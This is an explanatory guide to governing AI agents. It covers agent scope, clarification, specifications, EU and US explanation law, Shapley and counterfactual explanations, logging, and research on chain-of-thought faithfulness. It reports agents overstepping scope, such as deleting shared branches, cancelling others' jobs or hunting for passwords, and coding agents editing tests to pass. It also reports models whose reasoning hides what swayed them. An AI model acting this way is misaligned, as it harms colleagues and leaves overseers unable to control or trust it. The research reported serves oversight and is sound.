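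Another user typed "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

Neither agent was pursuing a purpose of its own. Anthropic classes much of this behaviour as overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help but takes more initiative than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is private. Overeager actions are hard for an overseer to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

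### Why serving the goal is not permission

Deleting the shared branches does, in a sense, clean up old branches. But an action can advance the goal and still fall outside the agent's scope, which is the set of actions, data and systems authorised for the task. Scope therefore needs separate attention.

One reason is that a goal usually states the benefit someone wants but not the harm they would accept to get it. The user who wants fewer branches hasn't said how much of other people's work the agent may delete. If advancing the goal were enough to justify an action, a broader goal would permit almost anything, and "keep our suppliers happy" would allow the invoice agent to pay every bill twice.

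The other reason is that users can't hand over authority they don't have. If a person may cancel her own job on the shared computers but not a colleague's, she can't authorise the agent to cancel the colleague's job, however badly she needs the machine. Likewise, a clerk who may schedule payments only up to a certain amount can't let the agent exceed it by telling it to finish the queue.

Anthropic applies a strict version of this principle in the automated check that screens some of Claude Code's actions. The check treats an action as authorised only if the user has asked for it or approved it. Asking "can we fix this?" does not give the agent permission to change anything. Similarly, an agent that meets a login error is not authorised to look for another password, even though one would let it finish the task.

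An agent has to choose steps that nobody listed, so the rule would be unworkable if taken literally. Anthropic lets Claude Code read and search files, and edit those in the current project, without this check, partly because programmers can review the edits in the project's version history. The strict reading applies to actions with real potential for harm, such as deleting shared data or sending information outside the company.

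That seems a sensible compromise for other agents too. The invoice agent can reasonably infer permission to open last year's orders, since a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. But it can't treat a payment that keeps bouncing as permission to change the supplier's bank details.

Between those cases, people will disagree about what an instruction implies. It is also easy to mistake consent to one action for consent to the next. If a clerk approves one payment without an order number because she knows the supplier, she hasn't given the agent permission to ignore order numbers on other payments. Even Anthropic's automated check, which a later section covers, errs mostly in judging whether the user's words cover the action.

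Developers haven't solved this in their newest models either. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Unlike OpenAI, its customers mostly can't retrain the models. A company that only writes its limits into a prompt should therefore expect an agent to overstep them now and then. It also needs technical limits on what the agent can reach, which a later section describes.

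### When agents ask

The simplest way to find out what an instruction means is to ask the person who gave it. Asking a clarifying question is one kind of escalation, which means the agent pauses and passes a decision to a person. The user could have answered "Do you mean the branches on your computer or the shared ones as well?" in seconds.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance of a wrong guess and on what the guess would cost. If *p* is the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong choice and *c* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

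*p* × *L* > *c*.

With the invented invoice figures, *L* is 500 euros and *c* is 5 euros, so the agent should refer any invoice with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Of the 40 extra invoices that the cautious agent referred, 8 (20%) were wrong, so referring them was easily worthwhile. Even an agent that is 95% sure a payment is correct should refer the invoice, because a 5% chance of error is five times the threshold.

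The rule only works if the agent judges its own uncertainty accurately, and the evidence on that is not very encouraging. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed important details from real programming problems and gave agents a simulated user who knew the full problem. The agents did better when they could ask the user questions, but they had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones and rarely asked unless the prompt encouraged them to. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

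Figures from actual use look more favourable. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Agents may therefore catch some uncertainties that their users would have missed. The figure doesn't measure how often the agent guessed when it should have asked, as it did with the job it tried to cancel. It also comes from the company that makes the agent.

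Given this evidence, it makes sense not to leave the decision about when to ask to the agent's judgement alone. The company can name the situations in which the agent must ask, such as an invoice without a matching order or a supplier with two bank accounts on file. These triggers are facts that the agent can look up, so they work even when its confidence in the answer is high. Encouraging the agent to ask when in doubt can cover the situations that nobody listed.

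An agent that asks too many questions causes the same approval fatigue as one that requests approval too often. It can help by grouping the questions that can wait and stating what it would do without an answer. "Invoice 212 has no order number; I'd hold it until Monday" is quicker to deal with than "What should I do about invoice 212?"

### Writing the goal down

An instruction for a task that an agent will repeat is worth turning into a short written specification. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) proposes one for programming agents, with a trigger that starts the work, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule, and a record of progress that the agent keeps in a file because the model keeps no memory between runs. Guardrails limit spending and mark the points that need human approval.

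The cases above suggest giving more prominence to the limits on means and to the questions that the agent must ask. For the invoice agent, the result could look like this:

| Part | Invented specification for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Every supplier receives the amount owed, once, in the right account, by the due date. |
| Limits on means | Read the invoice mailbox, the orders and the supplier records. Add payments to the queue. Change nothing else. |
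| Ask first | The invoice has no matching order, the amount differs from the order, or the bank details are new or changed. |
| Stop | Every invoice due this week is paid or referred, the bank connection fails, or repeated attempts make no progress. |
| Check of success | A clerk compares a sample of payments with the suppliers' own account statements. |

The outcome describes what the company wants and doesn't mention the number of invoices cleared, so paying a doubtful one brings the agent no closer to success. It also settles some questions that "pay the valid invoices" left open, such as whether a duplicate counts as valid.

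The limits work better as a list of what the agent may do than as a list of prohibitions. Any list of prohibitions for the invoice agent would miss something, and an agent trying to finish its task might do what the list failed to prohibit. A list of permissions will sometimes be too narrow, but then the agent has to come back and ask, which is usually less harmful than missing a prohibition.

Macedo recommends naming in advance the ways a run can end: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, or out of time or budget. The agent must never report an error or an exhausted budget as success. In the invoice example, if the bank connection fails at noon, the agent should report "blocked, 400 invoices unpaid", so that the clerk knows before suppliers complain. Naming these endings also lets the agent stop and report honestly when it can't complete a task, an option the agents in the Hugging Face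 incident may have lacked.

The check for success should use something other than the target, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter it. Macedo warns that programming agents sometimes edit a test instead of fixing the code that fails it, or write the expected answer into the program. An invoice agent could similarly change the order to match the invoice. The two would then agree, and only the supplier's statement, which the agent can't edit, would still show the right amount.

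It's unclear how many users do all this. Macedo classified fifty specifications in a public library and found that 74% named their possible endings and 66% had a goal that a test or rule could verify. Only 36% required human approval at any point, and 18% had the work checked by a different agent from the one that did it. The sample comes from one library, relies on Macedo's own classifications, and probably includes the more careful users. Macedo also didn't run any of the specifications, so we can't tell from the paper whether the ones with more safeguards produce better work.

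Macedo's advice is in some tension with the hospital study. Macedo prefers checks that a computer can run exactly, such as a test that a program passes or fails, because a model's opinion of its own work is unreliable. But predicted cost was also an exact and easily checked target, and it was the wrong one. An exact check makes it harder to dispute whether the agent met the target, but it can't show that meeting the target is what people need. Someone who understands the work has to compare the target with what people need from time to time.

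That comparison needn't require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), a follow-up to the hospital study, tested whether a method could spot the biased cost target from a small sample. Using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, the method still identified the least distorted of three targets. For a simpler test, the invoice company can take a few hundred old invoices with known correct outcomes, run the agent on them under each candidate instruction, and calculate what the mistakes and referrals would have cost. If the version that scores better on the company's target costs more, the company should change the target before the agent makes any real payments.

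## Requiring an explanation of a decision

Even an agent with a well-written goal will make decisions that people want explained. Suppose the invoice agent withholds the freelance designer's payment because the bank account on her invoice differs from the one in the supplier records. The designer, the clerk and the company's auditor may each ask why, and the same answer won't help all of them.

The designer needs to know which piece of information stopped her payment and how to correct it or object. The clerk has to decide before the four o'clock batch whether to step in, so she needs to see the two account numbers side by side and know whether the agent found a message announcing a change. Months later, the auditor wants to know whether the agent holds back freelancers' payments more often than companies'. For that he needs the same facts about thousands of decisions, recorded in the same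 form.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

European law gives the strongest rights to the person affected. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. For years it was unclear how much a company had to disclose, but the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

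The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. It claimed that any further details were protected as a trade secret.

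An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. She sued, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in concise and plain language, so that the person can tell which of her data were used. Otherwise she can't effectively contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation.

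An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose much more: CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted it to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It suggested that, for this kind of scoring, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

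That is easier to understand than a formula, but CK can't use it to recalculate her score. She can check her personal data under a separate part of Article 15. She will probably need help from a regulator or a court to find out whether the agency described its method truthfully.

The judgment also limits what a company can withhold as a trade secret. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court found that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. The authority may still decide that CK should see very little.

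### What the AI Act adds

Article 15(1)(h) helps less when a person makes the decision with advice from a machine. In the earlier hiring example, a manager carefully reviewed an AI ranking and then made up her own mind, so Article 22 didn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act could still help the rejected applicant. According to the Commission's *Article 86* page on the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

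The right applies when a deployer uses the output of a system on the Annex III list, other than one for critical infrastructure, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The invoice agent isn't on the list, so the designer can't use Article 86. People who already have the same right under another EU law can't use it either.

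Observers disagree about how much the right to an explanation will change. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes the right but expects its practical effect to be limited, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The right probably adds most in mixed decisions, where a human reviewer's involvement takes the case out of the GDPR's Article 22 but the reviewer relies on a machine's output.

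It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026.

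On a literal reading, the right already applies. But a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect in December 2027. Until a court settles the question, deployers would be wise to prepare answers, since they will need them within about a year either way.

A deployer must understand a system's output to explain it, and Article 13 is meant to help with that. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider might sell a system that can't explain individual results. These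 duties start on the same postponed dates as the other duties for high-risk systems.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her only that her score was too low isn't enough.

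The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied this to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders had to give specific reasons even if a "black-box" model, one whose workings people can't read, made those reasons hard to identify. A follow-up, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), dealt with the agency's own sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I. when making credit decisions* reported that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the form if it wasn't the real one. Applicants were entitled to the real reason even if it surprised or angered them.

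The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The legal duty doesn't depend on either circular, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The agency has since rewritten parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The core changes described in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, not refusal notices.

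American lenders therefore still appear to owe applicants specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to extract them from a complex model. Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued a new circular on this subject in May 2026. A column in a mortgage trade magazine is weak evidence that a federal document exists, so lenders should confirm the circular with the CFPB before relying on it.

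### Models simple enough to read

None of these laws prescribes a technical method. The most direct method is to use a model that people can read, such as a points table or a short list of rules. They can then follow the whole calculation from the applicant's data to the decision.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this approach in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019). One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The model predicts an arrest for:

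- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial score that the judge consulted in *State v. Loomis*. A defendant can check the rules against his own file in a minute and point out if the court has counted someone else's offence as his.

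Rudin argues mainly that a separate explanation of a black-box model can't be completely accurate. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it doesn't know whether her case is one of them. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. For data that come in columns with a clear meaning, such as income or age, she finds that careful work on the data usually removes most of the difference in accuracy.

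Research on pneumonia shows that people can catch dangerous mistakes in a model they can read. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model was a readable set of rules, which included a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This pattern was real in the records, but only because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Sending them home would have been dangerous. A neural network was more accurate than the readable models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might contain similar mistakes that nobody could see.

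That story also supports Rudin's critics, since the researchers gave up accuracy when they rejected the network. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues later built a model that predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as black-box methods did and showed the effect of each factor as a graph (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

Readable models have more trouble matching black-box models when the input is a photograph, a recording or free text, because no short list of rules can tell from raw pixels whether a scan shows a tumour. If a black-box model finds more tumours than any readable one, a hospital needs a very good reason to choose a readable model and miss those patients. Testing the black-box model thoroughly on the hospital's own scans might give more protection than readability would.

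Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative she offers would require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Buyers can demand this comparison even if no law requires it.

An agent needs a language model to read invoices in hundreds of layouts, but nobody can read through a language model to see how it reached a decision, as they could with a points table. The company can split the work so that the model extracts the account number and an ordinary program compares it with the supplier record, holding the payment if they differ. The model may still misread a digit, but the clerk can see that by looking at the invoice.

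### Dividing a score with Shapley values

If a lender does use a black-box model, it can estimate how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered her score. A common way to do this adapts the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among players whose contributions depend on one another. The facts about the applicant replace the players, and her score replaces the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the method into a widely used tool for explaining models.

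The lender supplies the model, the applicant's data and a reference group of other applicants. The method returns one number for each fact in her data, and these numbers add up to the difference between her score and the group's average.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their income and the payments they have missed in the past twelve months, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. The average score is 60. One applicant, with a low income and three missed payments, scores 30.

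To divide the 30 points she lost, the method asks what score the lender would expect if it knew only some of the facts. With only her income known, the expected score is 50. With only her missed payments known, it is 45. The effect of each fact depends on which one the lender learns first, so the method works through both orders and takes the average:

| Order in which the lender learns the facts | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
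|---|---|---|
| Income first | −10 (60 to 50) | −20 (50 to 30) |
| Missed payments first | −15 (45 to 30) | −15 (60 to 45) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −12.5 | −17.5 |

With more than two facts, the Shapley value of a fact *i* is its average effect over every possible order. In symbols:

φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of facts, *S* is a set of facts that the lender already knows, *s* is the number of facts in that set, and *v* is the expected score. The sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by all the positive whole numbers below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With two facts, the fraction is always one half, so the value for income is ½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (30 − 45)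 = −12.5.

An American lender could use these values to name missed payments as the main reason for the refusal and income as the second. They are less useful for predicting what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. The figure of −17.5 compares her with average applicants, so a clean record would not necessarily have earned her 17.5 more points.

The final values also don't show that the combination of low income and missed payments counted against her. The model would take off 10 points for the low income alone and 15 for the missed payments alone. It takes off another 5 because she has both problems, and the method splits those 5 points equally between the two values.

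The result also depends on the reference group. She lost 30 points compared with all applicants, but would have lost about 20 compared with applicants who only just passed, and the split between income and missed payments could also be different. The lender also has to decide how to fill in each fact it leaves out. For her missed payments, it can average over all applicants' payment records or only those of people with a similar income. If people on low incomes miss more payments, the two methods give different values for the same refusal.

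Calculating Shapley values for two facts requires four expected scores, but twenty facts require more than a million, so software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the values from a sample. A lender that gives applicants Shapley values should record the reference group and the estimation method so that an auditor can tell whether a change in the reasons came from the applicants or from these settings.

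### Saying what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The Court of Justice also suggested this kind of explanation for credit scores.

The lender supplies the model, the applicant's data, the result she wanted and a list of the facts that may change. A program searches for the smallest change to those facts that produces that result. It tries different inputs and checks the scores, so it doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. Somebody still has to define "smallest", for example by deciding how many euros of income count as much as one missed payment.

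For the invented applicant, the lender might write, "With one missed payment in the past twelve months instead of three, and the same income, you would have scored 52 and we would have approved the loan." She can't undo the missed payments, but if two of them will be more than a year old in four months, she can pay everything on time until then and apply again.

The lender could also have told her that she would have passed with 900 euros more income a month. Both statements may be true, but the one about income is useless to somebody who can't get a better-paid job. The lender's choice of counterfactual therefore determines whether the applicant learns anything she can use. It would be sensible to give her two or three and leave out changes she can't make, such as being younger. An auditor, however, should see any result that depends on age, because it may indicate discrimination.

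A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee a future decision, because the lender may replace its model within those four months or the applicant's income may fall. If the lender wants people to plan around such statements, it should tell applicants how long it will honour them.

Both methods take the data as given, so neither can show that the missed payments belong to this applicant rather than to a stranger with the same name. Neither shows whether the score predicts repayment, or whether it predicts the right thing. In the hospital study, even a perfect explanation of a patient's score would have listed the reasons for her predicted costs without mentioning that the programme was meant for people in need of care. An explanation of one decision also can't show that a lender turns down one group more often than another, because that requires comparing many decisions. The next section covers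 whether people make better decisions when they see such explanations.

### What to record when an agent acts

An agent that takes forty steps rarely produces a single score that can be attributed to a few facts. To explain what the agent did, the company needs a record made during the task. Running the task again may not reproduce the decision, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and the supplier's files may have changed.

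For the designer's invoice, an invented record could look like this:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Instruction | Version 7 of the written specification; name and version of the model |
| 09:14 | Data consulted | Invoice for 1,200 euros with an account ending in 4417; supplier record with an account ending in 9082 |
| 09:15 | Tool call | Search of the mailbox for a notice of new bank details; no result |
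| 09:15 | Stated reason | "Account differs from the supplier record and I found no notice of a change. Referring to a clerk." |
| 11:40 | Approval | The clerk phones the designer on the number already on file, confirms the new account and approves it |
| 11:41 | Tool call | Payment added to the queue; the bank's software accepts it |

The recorded instruction should include everything the model received, including the standing rules the provider or the company adds to each task. The record should also include a copy or fixed version of the data the agent saw at the time. After 11:40, a link to the supplier record would show the new account and make the agent's referral look like a mistake. For each tool call, the record should include both the request and the reply, because an agent may ask the bank to pay and overlook an error message.

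For each approval, the company should record who gave it, when, and what was on the screen. If the clerk saw only "Approve payment to known supplier?", the auditor should be able to find that out before blaming her. The company should also record failed and blocked actions, because somebody should know if an agent tried three times to change a supplier's bank details, even if the attempts did no harm.

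The stated reason is the only entry the model writes. It may not describe what produced the decision, so the record should keep it separate from the log of events. The surrounding software should write that log and store it where the agent can't edit it.

Such a record can serve all three people in the example if each sees a different part of it. The designer needs two sentences about the account number. The clerk needs the invoice and the supplier record next to each other, with the rest available if she wants it. The auditor can count how often the agent referred each type of supplier. Giving everybody the full log would repeat the problem from the Magentic-One test, where the record was complete but too long for anyone to read.

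The company can also use the record to test a counterfactual. It copies the case into a test system that can't move money, changes the account number to the one on file, and runs the agent several times on each version because its behaviour varies. If the agent holds the original invoice in 19 of 20 runs and pays the altered one in all 20, the account number very probably caused the hold, whatever reason the agent gave.

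### What to demand from a supplier

Many companies buy their agents and scoring systems, so they can explain decisions only as well as the supplier lets them. They can get the necessary access much more easily before signing the contract than after the first complaint.

The AI Act has useful wording even for systems it doesn't classify as high-risk. Under Annex IV (included in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy), providers of high-risk systems must document the system's general logic, what it optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. These documents are mainly for the authorities, so a customer who wants to see them should require access in the contract.

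A specification for the supplier could contain the following demands:

| Demand | What the supplier must provide | Test before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target | A description of what the system optimises for, its known weaknesses and its accuracy on cases like the customer's | Compare the target with what the customer wants |
| Readable alternative | The accuracy of the best readable model on the same task, or a reason why none is suitable | Run both on the customer's old cases |
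| Explanation for the person affected | The data used, the main reasons and at least one realistic change that would have altered the result, in plain language | Ask someone outside the project what they would do after reading it |
| Display for the overseer | The evidence for the proposed action next to the original documents, and any checks that failed | Time a clerk on twenty old cases |
| Record for the auditor | Instructions, data, tool calls, approvals and stated reasons for every decision, in a format the customer can search and export | Reconstruct one old decision without the supplier's help |
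| Method of explanation | The technique, reference group and estimation settings, with notice of any change | Repeat the same case and compare the reasons |
| Trade secrets | A promise to give disputed information to the competent authority or court | Have a lawyer check the confidentiality clause |
| Changes and storage | Notice before the model changes, and records that the agent can't alter, kept for an agreed time | Ask for the record of a decision made under an older version |

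The customer should choose the old cases for these tests, since a supplier will naturally demonstrate the ones its system explains well. Some should be decisions the customer knows were wrong. If the system explains a wrong payment as fluently as a correct one, and the evidence it displays doesn't help the clerk tell them apart, she will have little chance of stopping the next wrong payment.

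## Checking that explanations are true and useful

A supplier could deliver every explanation the contract requires and still mislead the people who read them. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision, and useful if it helps an overseer accept right decisions and reject wrong ones. It can have either quality without the other.

Suppose the invoice agent holds the designer's payment because it treats every freelancer as a risk, but gives the changed account number as its reason. That explanation is unfaithful. The clerk can still compare the two numbers, phone the designer and decide correctly whether to pay. But the auditor, checking whether the agent treats freelancers worse than companies, would reach the wrong conclusion.

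Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice and explains that the supplier, the amount and the order number all matched. That is why it paid, so the explanation is faithful. But the forger copied those details from a real order, and the explanation makes the clerk more likely to let the payment through.

### Changing the input to test the stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it. The model generates the chain of thought in the same way as any other text.

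To find out whether it does, researchers usually change something in the input and see whether the stated reasons mention it. *CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful version of the test. The researchers start with questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer, since the hint very probably caused the switch. Another model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The result is a simple fraction:

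faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

*CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model that guesses among four options will sometimes land on the hinted one by luck.

The company could try this on its invoice agent. It would take 100 old invoices that the agent rightly holds and add the line "The finance director has already approved this payment" to each. Suppose the agent now pays 30 of them and mentions the director's approval in its explanations for 12 of those 30 (these figures are also invented). Its faithfulness rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The 70 invoices it still holds don't count, because the added line didn't change the decision.

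The test can only find influences that somebody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether invoice A is older than invoice B, and also answers yes when asked whether B is older than A, at least one chain of thought must support a wrong answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests than other models, but they still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

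Other researchers cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake into it, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as information passing from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. An unfaithful model has a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer, so a hint in the prompt can change the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same.

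### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known hint experiments on reasoning models, which Anthropic published in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When training had led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

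That test covered only two models, both now old, so Young repeated it on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that the judges could assess from the text. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

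Most of this apparently large improvement over the 2025 results may come from how Young ran the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements, and the developer may have updated the model between the two studies.

The choice of judge alone can change the results. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

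| Hint that pointed to a wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
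| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably due to reasoning that mentions his opinion and then builds a separate case for the same answer. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 often didn't. Young compared the two methods with each other but didn't have people label the cases, so the table doesn't show which method is closer to the truth. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one method and first by the other, so the choice of method also affects which model looks best.

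A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often a hint changes the model's answer. Seed-1.6-Flash had the worst faithfulness rate, but hints changed its answer in only 22.4% of runs, compared with 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Multiplying each figure by the share of changes in which the model didn't acknowledge the hint gives the rate of unacknowledged influence, which is about 14% of runs for both models. A company that wants to know how often an agent will be swayed without telling anyone needs this combined rate, because the faithfulness rate alone would have made Qwen look better.

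The more worrying result for most overseers is that the final answers usually left out the hint. By a rough word count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This may not be concealment, since the models were only asked to choose one of four options. But a clerk who sees only the agent's closing summary will miss most of these admissions, so the company should keep both the summary and the reasoning.

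All this may change with the next model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, which means it is harder for readers to tell from it what the model is doing.

Stated reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as people need paper for long division. On easier questions, a model may reach its answer early and keep writing anyway. So the reasoning is probably most informative on hard cases.

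It is also better at raising suspicion than at removing it. The clerk learns something important if the agent writes that it is paying an invoice because of the line about the finance director, but very little if it doesn't mention the line.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show that a decision was right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of faithfulness with the correctness of the answers and found no consistently clear link across models and datasets. Answers that depended more on material outside the stated reasons did tend to be more uncertain. This pattern might help a company decide which answers to check, but somebody would still have to check them.

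### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Finding out whether explanations help people catch more errors requires experiments on people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran one of the largest, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited 1,626 people online, excluded those who failed a screening test, and gave the rest one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

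Earlier studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. It got 84% right on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. They also paid for correct answers, and people who simply copied the AI on the reviews couldn't earn the top bonuses.

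Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its recommendation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

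That average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanation made them more willing to accept the answer either way. Better writing doesn't solve the problem, since a competent author can make a decent case for almost any answer. A person wrote the arguments for the logic questions, including one for every wrong option.

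The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and participants may have learned to trust it less.

### Making people think first

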